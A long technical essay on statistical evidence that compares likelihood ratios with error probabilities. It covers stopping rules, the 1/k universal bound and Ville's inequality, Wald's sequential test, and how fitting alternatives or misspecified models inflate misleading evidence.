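Experiment A has c = 0.05 and B has c = 0.01, but any c from 0 to about 0.053 would give the same three ratios. As c increases over that range, α falls from 0.9 to 0.053. Someone who knows all three ratios still can't calculate the error rate without knowing how often each one occurs.

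### The same tosses under two plans

Experiments A and B might use different equipment, but a well-known coin example keeps the equipment and the data the same and changes only the plan. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) uses a case of this kind. Someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and tests the hypothesis that it is fair against the alternative that it favours heads.

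If she planned to toss 12 times, the results at least as extreme as hers are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 have at least 9 heads, so the p-value is 299/4,096 = 0.073.

If she planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail comes on toss 12 or later, which happens exactly when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 have at most two tails, so the p-value is 67/2,048 = 0.033. At the 5% level, she rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair under this plan but not under the plan of 12 tosses.

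The likelihood function is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan of 12 tosses and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan to stop at the third tail, where θ is the probability of heads. The functions are proportional, so the likelihood ratio of θ = 0.75 to θ = 0.5 is 4.8 under both plans. The constants differ because the second plan requires the last toss to be a tail, which rules out three quarters of the possible orders of 9 heads and 3 tails. The plans also differ in which other results are possible. Twelve heads and no tails can occur only under the first plan, and 20 heads with 3 tails only under the second.

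Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, works through the same numbers with red-eyed and white-eyed fruit flies, and gives a general reason why the plan drops out of the likelihood ratio. The probability of a complete record of an experiment is the product of two factors:

P(record) = g(record, θ) × s(record).

The factor g is the probability of the individual outcomes, here θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for any particular order of heads and tails. The factor s is the probability that, under the plan, tossing would continue that far and then stop. For both coin plans, s is 1 for a record on which the plan stops and 0 for any other. If s does not depend on θ, it has the same value under H0 and H1 and cancels in the likelihood ratio. It does not cancel in α, which is the sum of g × s over all records that lead to rejection, because s determines which records can occur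 under the plan.

Sometimes s does depend on θ, and then a likelihoodist must also take the plan into account. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Mayo repeats an example from Edwards, Lindman and Savage in which a man counting how often lions drink at a pool stops because they chase him away. The three apologised for the example and admitted that they could not think of a serious one.

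As with the coin, the p-value in the medical trial can depend on the stopping plan. It is 0.0026 with a fixed 17 patients, but 0.0015 for the team that planned to stop at the eighth failure, since that team needed at least 9 successes among the first 16 patients. A change of plan always alters the sample space, but it may leave the p-value unchanged. Suppose another team had planned to stop at the ninth success and had reached it with patient 17. Reaching it with fewer patients would then count as more extreme. The ninth success comes by patient 17 exactly when the first 17 patients include at least 9 successes, so that team's p-value is also 0.0026.

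### What the sample space must contain

To define α, a researcher has to list every way the experiment could have ended and give each its probability under H0. For β, she needs the probabilities under H1. The probabilities under each hypothesis must add up to 1, so if the experiment might never end, she has to include that possibility too. For example, an experiment that stops at the third tail would never end if the coin had two heads. She then has to say which results lead to rejection or, for a p-value, which results count as at least as extreme as the one she observed.

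Results are easy to rank when they all come from the same number of patients, but if the number can vary, the researcher has to choose how to rank them. Suppose a team treats 17 patients and rejects H0 if 7 or more recover. If 5 or 6 recover, it treats another 17 and rejects H0 if the total reaches 12 out of 34. If fewer than 5 recover, it stops without rejecting H0. Under H0, the probability of rejecting after the first 17 patients is 0.038, and the probability of rejecting after the extension is 0.012. The whole procedure therefore has a size of 0.050, even when 7 of the first 17 patients recover and the extension never happens.

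The p-value for 7 successes in 17 now depends on how the team ranks it against results from 34 patients:

| Results ranked by | Is 12 of 34 at least as extreme as 7 of 17? | P-value for 7 of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors above 20% | Yes (2.23 against 2.18) | 0.050 |
| Share of patients who recovered | No (35% against 41%) | 0.039 |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.8 to 0.2 | No (1/1,048,576 against 1/64) | 0.038 |

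All three rankings are defensible, and all would have given a p-value of 0.038 if the number of patients had been fixed at 17. The extension matters much less if the observed result is far from the cut-off. For 9 successes in 17 patients, the p-value is 0.0028 if the team ranks by standard errors and 0.0026 if it uses either of the other rankings.

### Plans that nobody recorded

In real studies the list of possible endings is often uncertain. Berger and Wolpert imagine an experimenter who died without recording the stopping rule. The data survive, but nobody can compute a p-value from them without guessing the rule. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give a smaller example with five observations, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The experimenter may have planned to take five observations or to stop after two 1s in a row, or a manager may have stopped an expensive study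 because the results already looked good enough. The data are the same in each case, and so is the likelihood ratio between any two simple hypotheses chosen in advance.

A plan has to cover more than when to stop. In another of Berger and Wolpert's examples, an experimenter has two treatment groups and a control group. The first treatment does not differ significantly from the control at the 10% level. He then pools the second treatment group with the controls, and the first treatment becomes significantly better at the 2% level. He explains that he never expected the second treatment to have an effect. The 2% is a legitimate error probability only if he had always meant to pool the groups, and the patients' results cannot show whether he had.

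Studies that might have continued are even harder to handle, because even the experimenter may not know the plan. Berger and Wolpert describe a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations, with a known standard deviation of 1, to test the hypothesis H0 that the true mean is 0. The observed mean is 0.2, which is 2 standard errors from 0 and beyond the usual cut-off of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and he says that he would have taken another 100 observations. That plan gives him two chances to reject H0, so the cut-off for each test must rise to 2.18 to keep the overall probability of rejecting a true H0 at 5%. His result is therefore no longer significant, and he has to take the second 100 observations.

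The scientist comes back with 200 observations and a mean 2.2 standard errors from 0, which clears the new cut-off. The statistician asks the same question again, and this time the scientist answers that he would have continued if his grant had been renewed. The statistician can't tell him whether his result is significant until the funding agency decides on the renewal. Berger and Wolpert write that anyone who uses error probabilities must include the stopping rule, "even if it exists only in the imagination of the experimenter", so they do not think the statistician has made a mistake. They take this requirement as a reason to doubt error probabilities.

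Mayo, on her blog Error Statistics (2025), rejects this account of what error statisticians require. She considers a researcher who fixed the sample size at 100 in advance, took 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02. He might have been tempted to keep sampling if the result had been disappointing, but he did not, and in her view the p-value is still valid. She argues that if such temptations counted, no p-value would ever be valid, since any honest researcher might in other circumstances have searched through subgroups for something to report. A researcher who admits to the temptation may deserve a closer audit next time, but his admission does not weaken his current result.

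A commenter on the post answered that a p-value always requires an assumption about what the researchers would have done with different data. On this view, the p-values differ because Mayo assumes that sampling would have stopped at 100 whatever happened, while Berger and Wolpert assume that it might have continued. Another commenter replied that the protocol matters, not the researcher's thoughts.

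Mayo's reply works for her own example, where the researcher followed a plan. But Berger and Wolpert's scientist had decided only on a first batch of 100, so his answer to the statistician's question is the only available evidence of what the procedure was. A detailed protocol written in advance would remove much of this difficulty, but not all of it, because grants, illnesses and managers can end or extend a study in ways the protocol doesn't cover.

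Chugg and colleagues describe a trial that could really have been extended. A team runs a trial planned for 50 patients and tells its manager only that the result is promising but not conclusive. He asks for another 30 patients, but cancels the extension when he hears that the p-value is 0.1. Although the trial ended at the planned 50, Chugg and colleagues hold that its p-value is no longer valid, because with other data the trial would have continued to 80 patients.

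If H0 is true, 5% of trials like this one have a p-value of 0.05 or less after 50 patients. Suppose that those trials stop and report that value, and that some of the others continue to 80 patients and then also report 0.05 or less. More than 5% of trials now report a value that low, so a reader who interprets 0.05 as a 5% error rate underestimates how often a useless treatment would produce such a report. The original p-values would stay valid only if extending trials did not make low values more common, which would defeat the purpose of extending them. Chugg and colleagues find this dependence on results that did not occur disturbing because people often cannot know what they would have done with data they never saw.

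Mayo lists the "irrelevance of the sample space" as both an attraction and a defect of the law of likelihood. Likelihoodists think error probabilities mix the evidence with things that have no bearing on it, such as how many patients a manager would have paid for if the results had been different. Error statisticians object that the likelihood ratio leaves out how easily the procedure could have produced an equally impressive result if H0 were true, which they think does bear on the evidence.

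## How often does a likelihood ratio mislead when both hypotheses are fixed in advance?

If H0 and H1 are both simple and the researcher chose them before seeing the data, then when H0 is true, the probability of a likelihood ratio of k or more in favour of H1 is at most 1/k. For example, the probability is at most 1/8 for a ratio of 8 or more, and at most 1/32 for a ratio of 32 or more. Likelihoodists call this limit the universal bound. It holds for every sample size and every pair of distributions, and it needs no prior probabilities. It gives likelihoodists a good answer to the objection that a likelihood ratio ignores how easily the procedure could have produced it if H0 were true.

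### The 1/k bound

The proof is short, and Rohde (2014), in *Pure Likelihood Methods*, gives it in this form. Let M be the set of results with a likelihood ratio of at least k. For every result x in M, p1(x) is at least k·p0(x), so p0(x) is at most p1(x)/k. Adding up over M gives

P0(M) ≤ P1(M)/k ≤ 1/k,

where the last step holds because P1(M) is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

A second route to the bound starts from the expected value of the ratio under H0. To find it, weight each possible ratio by its probability under H0 and add:

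Σ p0(x) × p1(x)/p0(x) = Σ p1(x) = 1.

(The sum falls below 1 if H1 allows some results that H0 rules out.) Ratios are never negative, so if a ratio of k or more had a probability above 1/k, those results alone would make the expected value greater than 1.

Ratios near 1 can be rare even when the expected value is 1. In the trial of 17 patients, the most probable result under H0 is 3 successes, which gives a ratio of about 1/4,000,000. More than half of the expected value comes from results of 14 or more successes, which have ratios above 4,000,000 and a combined probability under H0 of about 6 in 100 million.

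The probability of misleading evidence equals 1/k only if every result in M has a ratio of exactly k and H1 always produces a result in M. The two urns meet both conditions, so two white balls, with a ratio of 4, mislead 25% of the time. In the medical trial, a ratio of 4 or more misleads 0.26% of the time, far below the 25% limit.

### Looking after every patient

A researcher who checks the likelihood ratio after each patient, and stops as soon as she likes the result, has many more chances to find misleading evidence. But the probability that the ratio ever favors the false hypothesis by a factor of k or more is still at most 1/k. This is because the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $k is at most 1/k, no matter when he plans to stop.

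A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything he has on each patient in turn. A success multiplies his money by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. His money therefore always equals the likelihood ratio so far. If H0 is true, the expected value of each multiplier is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1,

so the bet is fair. Now let him quit when his money reaches k, or after patient N if it never does. Quitting early cannot turn a fair bet into a favourable one, so his expected final amount is still 1. If q is his probability of reaching k, he ends with at least k in those cases and with at least nothing in the others, so kq is at most 1. This is true for every N, however large, so it is also true if he may go on for ever:

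P0(ratio ≥ k after some number of patients) ≤ 1/k.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on the analysis of rare events, sets out the formal version of this argument.

The result, now called Ville's inequality, goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) recounts that his 1939 doctoral thesis connected probability theory with betting and introduced the martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Under H0, the gambler's money is a martingale. Rohde credits the version for likelihood ratios to Robbins's *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1970).

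Ordinary p-values have no such protection. Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, consider someone who tosses a fair coin until the share of heads is a chosen number of standard errors from one half. She is certain to get there eventually, even if she chose five standard errors, though the expected number of tosses is infinite. They also calculate the expected likelihood ratio when she stops, comparing the fair coin with the hypothesis that all probabilities of heads from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If she starts checking after 100 tosses and stops at two standard errors, her result is "significant", but by their approximation the expected ratio is about 0.25, which favours the fair coin.

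Repeated looks still make misleading evidence more common. In the medical trial, the ratio reaches 4 as soon as successes outnumber failures by one. If H0 is true and the researcher keeps adding patients until this happens, the probability q that it ever does is exactly 1/4. The gambler ends with either 4 units or, in the limit, nothing, and his expected final amount equals the 1 unit he started with, so 4q = 1. Most of this risk comes from the first patient, who recovers with probability 0.2. Even if the researcher stops after at most 17 patients, the probability is 24.98%. A ratio of 4 or more therefore favours the wrong hypothesis 0.26% of the time if she looks once, after patient 17, and about a hundred times as often if she looks after every patient and stops at the first ratio of 4. Likelihoodists are right that no stopping plan can raise the probability above 1/4, but the plan determines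 how close to 1/4 it comes.

When there is no limit on how often a researcher can check the data, most of the remaining gap between the actual risk and the 1/k bound comes from overshoot, where the ratio jumps past k without landing on it. In the trial, the ratio can't equal 8, so a researcher waiting for a ratio of at least 8 has to wait until it reaches 16, and her risk is 1/16 instead of 1/8. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice, because overshoot often has little effect.

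*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality covers one experiment and one ratio, followed for as long as the researcher likes. The inequality does not by itself allow her to redesign the later part of the experiment, or change how she computes the ratio, after seeing the early results.

### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald used the running likelihood ratio as a test in 1945. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) notes that he did so without explicitly using martingales. His sequential probability ratio test has an upper threshold A and a lower threshold B. The researcher stops and rejects H0 if the ratio is at least A, stops and accepts H0 if it is at most B, and otherwise treats another patient.

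To choose A, consider all the records on which the test ends by rejecting H0. On each of them the final ratio is about A, so together they are about A times as probable under H1 as under H0. Their total probability is the power, 1 − β, under H1 and α under H0. The same reasoning applies to the records on which the test accepts H0. The thresholds are therefore

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

For a Type I error rate of 5% and power of 80%, A is 0.8/0.05 = 16 and B is 0.2/0.95 = 0.21.

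The word "about" matters here. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's formulas assume the ratio lands exactly on a threshold. When it overshoots, one of the two error rates can exceed its target, although their sum cannot exceed α + β. The thresholds 1/α and β are safe for both, by Ville's inequality applied once in each direction. In the medical trial the ratio moves only in powers of 4, which makes the exact error rates easy to compute:

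| Thresholds for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2 | Rejects H0 when | Accepts H0 when | Actual α | Actual β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's: 16 and 0.21 | Successes lead by 2 | Failures lead by 2 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Safe: 20 and 0.2 | Successes lead by 3 | Failures lead by 2 | 0.015 | 0.062 |

Wald's version misses its 5% target because the ratio can land exactly on the upper threshold, 16, but can only overshoot the lower one, 0.21. Fischer and Ramdas point out that two packages for the statistical language R use Wald's approximate thresholds anyway.

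With Wald's thresholds, the sequential ratio test needs 2.9 patients on average under either hypothesis, whereas a trial with a fixed number of patients needs 5 to achieve almost the same error rates (it rejects H0 on 3 or more successes). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of a given sequential ratio test has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis.

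With the safe thresholds, the researcher also does not have to list every way the study could end, as she would to calculate an exact α. If she rejects H0 only when the likelihood ratio against it is 20 or more, her Type I error rate is at most 5%, even if a manager cuts the study short.

### A limit is not a calibration

The true rate can be well below the bound of 1/k, so 1/k is not generally the error rate for a ratio of k. The gap depends on how well the experiment separates the two hypotheses.

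Take normal measurements with a known standard deviation, and let the means under H0 and H1 lie d standard errors apart, with H1 the higher. If the sample mean is z standard errors above its H0 value, the likelihood ratio is exp(dz − d²/2). It is at least k when z is at least d/2 + ln k/d, so the probability of misleading evidence is

1 − Φ(d/2 + ln k/d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

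The table gives the chances for k = 8 if H0 is true. The second column shows how many observations produce each d when the two means are half a standard deviation apart.

| d | Observations | Ratio of 8 or more (misleading) | Ratio between 1/8 and 8 (weak) | Ratio of 1/8 or less (favours H0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.021 | 0.495 | 0.484 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0.019 | 0.319 | 0.662 |
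| 4 | 64 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.931 |

Misleading evidence first becomes more common as the sample grows, and then rarer. With 4 observations, a ratio of 8 in either direction is unusual because the hypotheses predict such similar data. By 64 observations, the predictions are so far apart that when H0 is true, the sample mean is rarely near the H1 value. In 2000 Royall described the curve of the probability of misleading evidence against sample size, which he called the bump function.

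The probability of misleading evidence peaks where d/2 + ln k/d is smallest, at d = √(2 ln k). Its maximum is Φ(−√(2 ln k)), which is 0.021 for k = 8 and 0.004 for k = 32, compared with universal bounds of 0.125 and 0.031. Rohde shows that the maximum is always below the bound by a factor of at least 2√(π ln k), which is 5.1 for k = 8 and grows slowly with k.

Likelihoodists can fairly cite these figures as reassurance. In a large sample with one look at the end, the normal formula is a good approximation for many kinds of data, and a ratio of 8 or more in favor of a false hypothesis is much rarer than one in eight. But the rate varies with d. It is practically zero at d = 0.1, 0.5% at d = 1, and 2.1% at d = 2.

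### Hacking's captured tank

When Hacking gave up the law of likelihood in 1972, he used an example in which the bound is exact. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* reprints the passage. An army captures an enemy tank at random and reads the serial number 2176 on its engine. The enemy numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and the army wants to know how many the enemy has made.

If the total is N, each number from 1 to N has probability 1/N. The captured tank's number therefore has probability 1/2176 if the total is 2176 and 1/3000 if it is 3000. The likelihood ratio for 2176 over 3000 is 3000/2176, or about 1.38. Hacking then imagined measuring the width of a grating, with normally distributed errors, and getting the same ratio between two possible widths. He had "no inclination to say" that the relative support was exactly the same in the two cases.

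Hacking reported an intuition and did not calculate the error rates, which differ a great deal between the captured-number example and a comparison of two normal means. Suppose the army had chosen the totals 2176 and 3000 in advance, and 3000 is correct. The likelihood ratio for 2176 over 3000 is 1.38 whenever the captured number is 2176 or less, which has probability 2176/3000 = 72.5%, or exactly 1/k, where k is the ratio. In the other 27.5% of cases the ratio is 0, because a higher number rules out a total of 2176. For two normal means, the probability of a ratio of 1.38 or more in favour of the wrong one is at most Φ(−√(2 ln 1.38)), about 21%.

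A ratio of 1.38 is very weak evidence, but the gap persists at higher ratios. If the army records seven serial numbers at random, with repeats allowed, and all are 2176 or less, the ratio is 1.38 to the seventh power, or about 9.5. This happens 10.6% of the time if the total is 3000. When the hypotheses are two normal means, a misleading ratio that large occurs at most 1.7% of the time.

Someone who starts at even odds ends with a probability of 58% for the favoured hypothesis, whether the ratio of 1.38 came from the tank or from the grating. This is the best reason to say that the support is the same in both cases. An error statistician would consider the tank the weaker case, because a total of 2176 would often get the same support even if it were false. Mayo expects likelihoodists to answer Hacking by appealing to background information and by separating evidence from belief and action.

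Royall would not try to correct the mismatch. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains that likelihoodists hold that the ratio contains all the relevant evidence once the data have been collected. They use probabilities of misleading evidence only to plan a study, and do not report them as a property of the result.

### Planning a study

A likelihoodist planning a study has to consider that the evidence may be misleading, with a ratio of k or more in favor of the false hypothesis, or weak, with a ratio between 1/k and k. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017) uses 8 and 32, the ratios from three and five white balls, as benchmarks for moderate and strong evidence. The researcher picks k and then finds a sample size that makes both misleading and weak evidence improbable under each hypothesis.

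Weak evidence is usually a bigger problem than misleading evidence. Rohde takes two means half a standard deviation apart and applies the standard sample size formula for a one-sided test with α = 0.05 and power 0.8, which gives 25 observations. With that sample and k = 8, the evidence is weak or misleading 34% of the time, and the table above shows that it is nearly always weak in these cases. Reducing the 34% to 20% requires 38 observations, or about 52 if k = 32. A study with conventional power can therefore easily end with a correct rejection of H0 and a ratio below 8.

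This way of planning keeps k constant as the sample grows, whereas a Neyman–Pearson test usually keeps α constant. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) regard this as its main advantage in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*. With k constant, the probabilities of weak and misleading evidence both approach zero as the sample grows. A 5% test rejects a true H0 5% of the time even with a million observations, because the extra data only reduce β. Neyman–Pearson theory doesn't require α to stay constant, however, and a researcher could also lower it as the sample grows.

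Blume and Choi extend the planning to trials in which researchers check the data repeatedly. For normal data with means Δ standard deviations apart, they approximate the probability that the ratio ever reaches k in favour of a false H1 by

exp(−0.583Δ)/k.

The exponential term corrects for overshoot. With Δ = 0.5 and k = 8, the result is 0.093, which is below the bound of 0.125 but more than four times the worst rate for a single look. Blume and Choi describe an unscrupulous investigator who keeps collecting data until they favour his pet hypothesis, and who still fails at least seven times in eight. Real trials have limited budgets and seldom stop after the first few patients, so their rates are lower. These results assume that the investigator chose his hypothesis before he began. If he can also choose it from the data, he can succeed much more often.

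Blume and Choi use the method for cancer survival trials, where researchers compare how quickly patients in two groups die or relapse. The 1/k bound also holds for the partial likelihood usually used in these trials, which depends on the order of these events but not their exact times.

### When neither hypothesis is true

Every guarantee so far assumes that H0 or H1 is true, but a success probability of 0.5 fits the medical data far better than either. If θ is 0.5, the gambler's bet is no longer fair. The expected value of each multiplier is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 2.125, so his expected fortune more than doubles with every patient.

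This makes a large ratio more likely. If θ = 0.5 and each trial has 17 patients, the ratio is at least 64 in favour of 0.8 in 31% of trials and at least 64 in favour of 0.2 in another 31%, although the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. A researcher who checks the ratio after every patient and continues until it reaches any chosen value in favour of 0.8 is certain to get there eventually. The test's error rates are misleading in the same way. The rule "reject H0 on 9 or more successes" has α and β of 0.0026 each, but at θ = 0.5 it selects 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time.

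One could object that no answer is wrong when the two hypotheses are equally bad. So let θ be 0.45, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.8. The ratio after 17 patients is still 64 or more in favour of 0.8 in 18% of trials, where the bound would allow 1.6%. With unlimited looks it reaches 16 at some point with probability 67%, where Ville's inequality would allow 6%. (A θ below 0.2 does no harm, because the expected multiplier is then less than 1 and the bet favours the house.)

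Dennis and colleagues worked out what happens to both methods as the sample grows. They measured how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. In their example, H0 is a success probability of 0.75, H1 is 0.5, and the truth is 0.65. The truth is slightly closer to H0, so they counted choosing H1 as an error.

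A test of H0 with a nominal size of 5% makes this error about 70% of the time with 100 trials and more than 99% of the time with 400. The test is designed to detect departures from 0.75, and with enough data it detects that the true probability is different, at 0.65. An error statistician could reply that rejecting 0.75 is no mistake, since 0.75 is false, and that the mistake is concluding that the probability must be 0.5. Dennis and colleagues accept that the problem in this example disappears if the researcher tests "0.75 or more" against "less than 0.75", because one of the hypotheses is then true. They add that the wider hypotheses can also be wrong, for instance if the successes vary more than they would in independent trials with a constant probability.

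The likelihood ratio does better in this example, but only with large samples. With 100 trials, a ratio of 8 or more in favour of 0.5 occurs about 23% of the time, nearly twice the universal bound. The rate falls to about 9% with 1,000 trials and 3% with 2,000, and continues towards zero. But if the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, then as the sample grows, each gets a ratio of at least k in its favour about half the time, no matter how large k is.

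A likelihood ratio can sometimes be corrected when the assumed distribution is wrong, for example because related individuals give correlated results. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016) describes an adjustment, published by Royall and Tsou in 2003, that makes the ratio a valid measure of evidence again under certain conditions. The first condition is that the working model still estimates the quantity the researcher wants to know. The adjustment does not help if patients do respond independently but the researcher considered only response rates of 0.2 and 0.8 when the true rate was 0.5.

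## What happens when the alternative is fitted to the data?

The 1/k bound covers only hypotheses that the researcher chose before seeing the data. Royall used a deck of cards to show what can happen when the hypothesis is chosen afterward, in a passage that *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* reprints. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. That card has probability 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the draw supports the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52, which is more than the factor of 32 from five white balls in a row, the benchmark for strong evidence.

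Whatever card is drawn, the likelihood ratio favors a deck made up of 52 copies of that card over a normal deck by 52 to 1. If the alternative is chosen after the draw, the ratio is therefore misleading with probability 1 when the deck is normal. Royall admitted that this "seems unfair". If he had specified a deck of 52 aces of diamonds before the shuffle, a normal deck would have produced the misleading ratio with probability 1/52, the maximum the bound allows.

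### Where the proof breaks

The proof of the bound depends on the fact that P1(M), the probability under H1 of a ratio of at least k, cannot exceed 1. Now suppose H1 is composite, and for each result x the researcher uses whichever member of H1 fits x best. Write p̂(x) for the probability which that member gives to x. The ratio p̂(x)/p0(x) is the maximised likelihood ratio, and the same argument gives

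P0(maximised ratio ≥ k) ≤ C/k, where C = Σ p̂(x).

The values p̂(x) come from different members of H1, so together they do not form a probability distribution and C can be greater than 1. In the card example, each of the 52 cards has a fitted probability of 1, so C is 52. The limit for a ratio of 52 is then 52/52 = 1, which every probability satisfies.

For the 17 patients, suppose H1 allows any success probability from 0 to 1. The value that best fits s successes is s/17, and adding up the fitted probabilities for 0 to 17 successes gives C = 5.86. For the 9 successes observed, the maximised ratio is

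((9/17)/0.2)⁹ × ((8/17)/0.8)⁸ = 91.

Fitting the alternative to the data raises the ratio from 4, its value when the alternative was 0.8, to 91, but the result is no rarer under H0. The maximised ratio is at least 91 only when there are 9 or more successes (at the other extreme, 0 successes gives only 44), and these are exactly the results for which the ratio for 0.8 is at least 4. Their probability under H0 is 0.0026. Someone who grades ratios on a fixed scale would therefore call the evidence weak when the alternative is 0.8 and very strong when it is fitted, although the error rate is the same.

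### Birnbaum's measuring instrument

Allan Birnbaum, who had argued for the likelihood principle in 1962, published an example in 1969 that he thought counted against it. An instrument gives a single whole-number reading of an unknown quantity μ. Either the instrument is perfect, or its errors range up to 99 in each direction, with small errors more probable than large ones. Suppose the reading is 17. Under the hypothesis "μ is 17 and the instrument is perfect", this reading has probability 1. If the instrument is imprecise, the probability is at most about 0.01, whatever μ is. The likelihood ratio therefore favours a perfect instrument by at least about 100 to 1, as it would have for any other reading.

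The pharmacologist Michael Lew argues in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* that Birnbaum mishandled μ. The question is how precise the instrument is, so μ is a nuisance parameter, a quantity that is not of interest but needs a value before the data's probability under each hypothesis can be calculated. Lew removes it by counting the different values in the readings. A single reading always contains one value, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and there is no evidence either way. He also objects that Birnbaum fits two parameters to one observation, and says that a second reading removes the problem.

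Lew's first remedy works better than his second. If two readings agree, the likelihood ratio favours the best-fitting perfect instrument over the best-fitting imprecise one by 10,000 to 1. An imprecise instrument gives matching readings with probability 1 in 150, not below 1 in 10,000 as Lew says. The readings may agree on any value, so the probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible errors. The fitted ratio of 10,000 is therefore misleading far more often than the once in 10,000 that the 1/k bound would allow. If we use only the number of different values among the readings, agreement gives a ratio of 150, and an imprecise instrument produces that misleading ratio with probability exactly 1 in 150.

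David Cox and David Hinkley simplified Birnbaum's example in a way that avoids both of Lew's objections. An observation can be any whole number from 1 to 100. If a parameter θ is 0, all 100 numbers are equally probable. If θ is some other number r, the observation is certain to be r. Whatever number is observed, the likelihood ratio favors the matching θ over 0 by 100 to 1. The example has one parameter for one observation, and no nuisance parameter. If θ is 0 and the researcher names the rival value in advance, that ratio occurs only 1% of the time.

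### How large a fitted ratio has to be

These examples are extreme because every possible result has its own hypothesis that makes it certain. Most statistical models are less flexible, and for many of them a researcher can work out how much fitting the alternative inflates the likelihood ratio.

For normal measurements with a known standard deviation, the best-fitting mean is the sample mean. If it is z standard errors from the mean specified by H0, the maximised likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2), and twice its logarithm is z². Under H0, z is a standard normal variable, so z² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With r unknown means, each with its own independent measurements, the ratios multiply and the squares add, so twice the logarithm of the combined ratio has a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom.

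The American statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that this holds approximately in large samples for many other models:

2 ln(maximised ratio) ≈ chi-squared with r degrees of freedom, under H0,

where r is the number of parameters that H0 fixes and H1 leaves free. The theorem has regularity conditions. The H0 values must not lie at the edge of their permitted range, the set of possible results must not depend on the parameters, and the number of parameters must not grow with the sample. The card example fails them, since each trick deck makes 51 cards impossible.

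| Free parameters | Maximised ratio needed for a 5% error rate | Chance of 8 or more under H0 | Chance of 32 or more under H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 253 | 53% | 23% |
| 10 | 9,400 | 94% | 73% |

With two free parameters, the chance of a ratio of k or more when H0 is true is exactly 1/k under Wilks's approximation, because a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). The chance is lower with one free parameter and higher with three or more. So a researcher who fits one parameter and looks at the data once stays within the earlier bound of 1/k, at least in large samples. With ten free parameters, more than half of studies of a true H0 give a ratio above 100.

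The approximation works well even with 17 patients. For a maximised ratio of 91 or more, it gives a probability of 0.27%, and the exact value is 0.26%. For a ratio of 8 or more, it gives 4.1%, and the exact value is 3.3%, which is the probability of either no successes or at least 8.

Some likelihoodists nevertheless use the maximised ratio as a measure of evidence for composite hypotheses. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, defends it as the only measure that meets his two requirements. It agrees with Bayes' theorem under some choice of prior, and it never gives a hypothesis more support than a broader hypothesis that includes it. A Bayes factor, which averages over the parameters instead of fitting them, can fail the second requirement.

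Bickel's scale calls a ratio of 128 or more "overwhelming" evidence. With ten free parameters, the ratio against a true H0 reaches that level 47% of the time. He accepts that anyone who wants a stated error rate has to calibrate the ratio. He also points out that the ratio can never favor a simple H0, because the best-fitting value in a surrounding range always fits at least as well. His remedy for both problems is to combine the realistic model with one that has fewer free parameters.

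### Parameters nobody asked about

Fitting can mislead even when the two hypotheses of interest are fixed in advance. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the standard example in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures each of n patients twice with the same instrument to find the variance σ² of the instrument's errors. The errors are normal, and each patient's true value is a nuisance parameter. The laboratory compares H0: σ² = 1 with H1: σ² = 1/2. Suppose H0 is true.

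Under either hypothesis, the best-fitting true value for a patient is the average of his two readings. If the readings differ by d, putting that average into both likelihoods gives a ratio for this patient of

2 × exp(−d²/4).

Under H0, d² is 2 on average, so the logarithm of this ratio is ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.19 on average. The evidence for the false hypothesis therefore tends to grow by a factor of 1.21 with every patient. With 100 patients, a typical ratio is about 240 million, and the ratio exceeds 8 in nearly 99% of studies. This happens because the fitted value lies halfway between the two readings, closer to them than the true value usually is, which makes the instrument look more precise than it is. Wilks's theorem does not apply here because each new patient adds a parameter.

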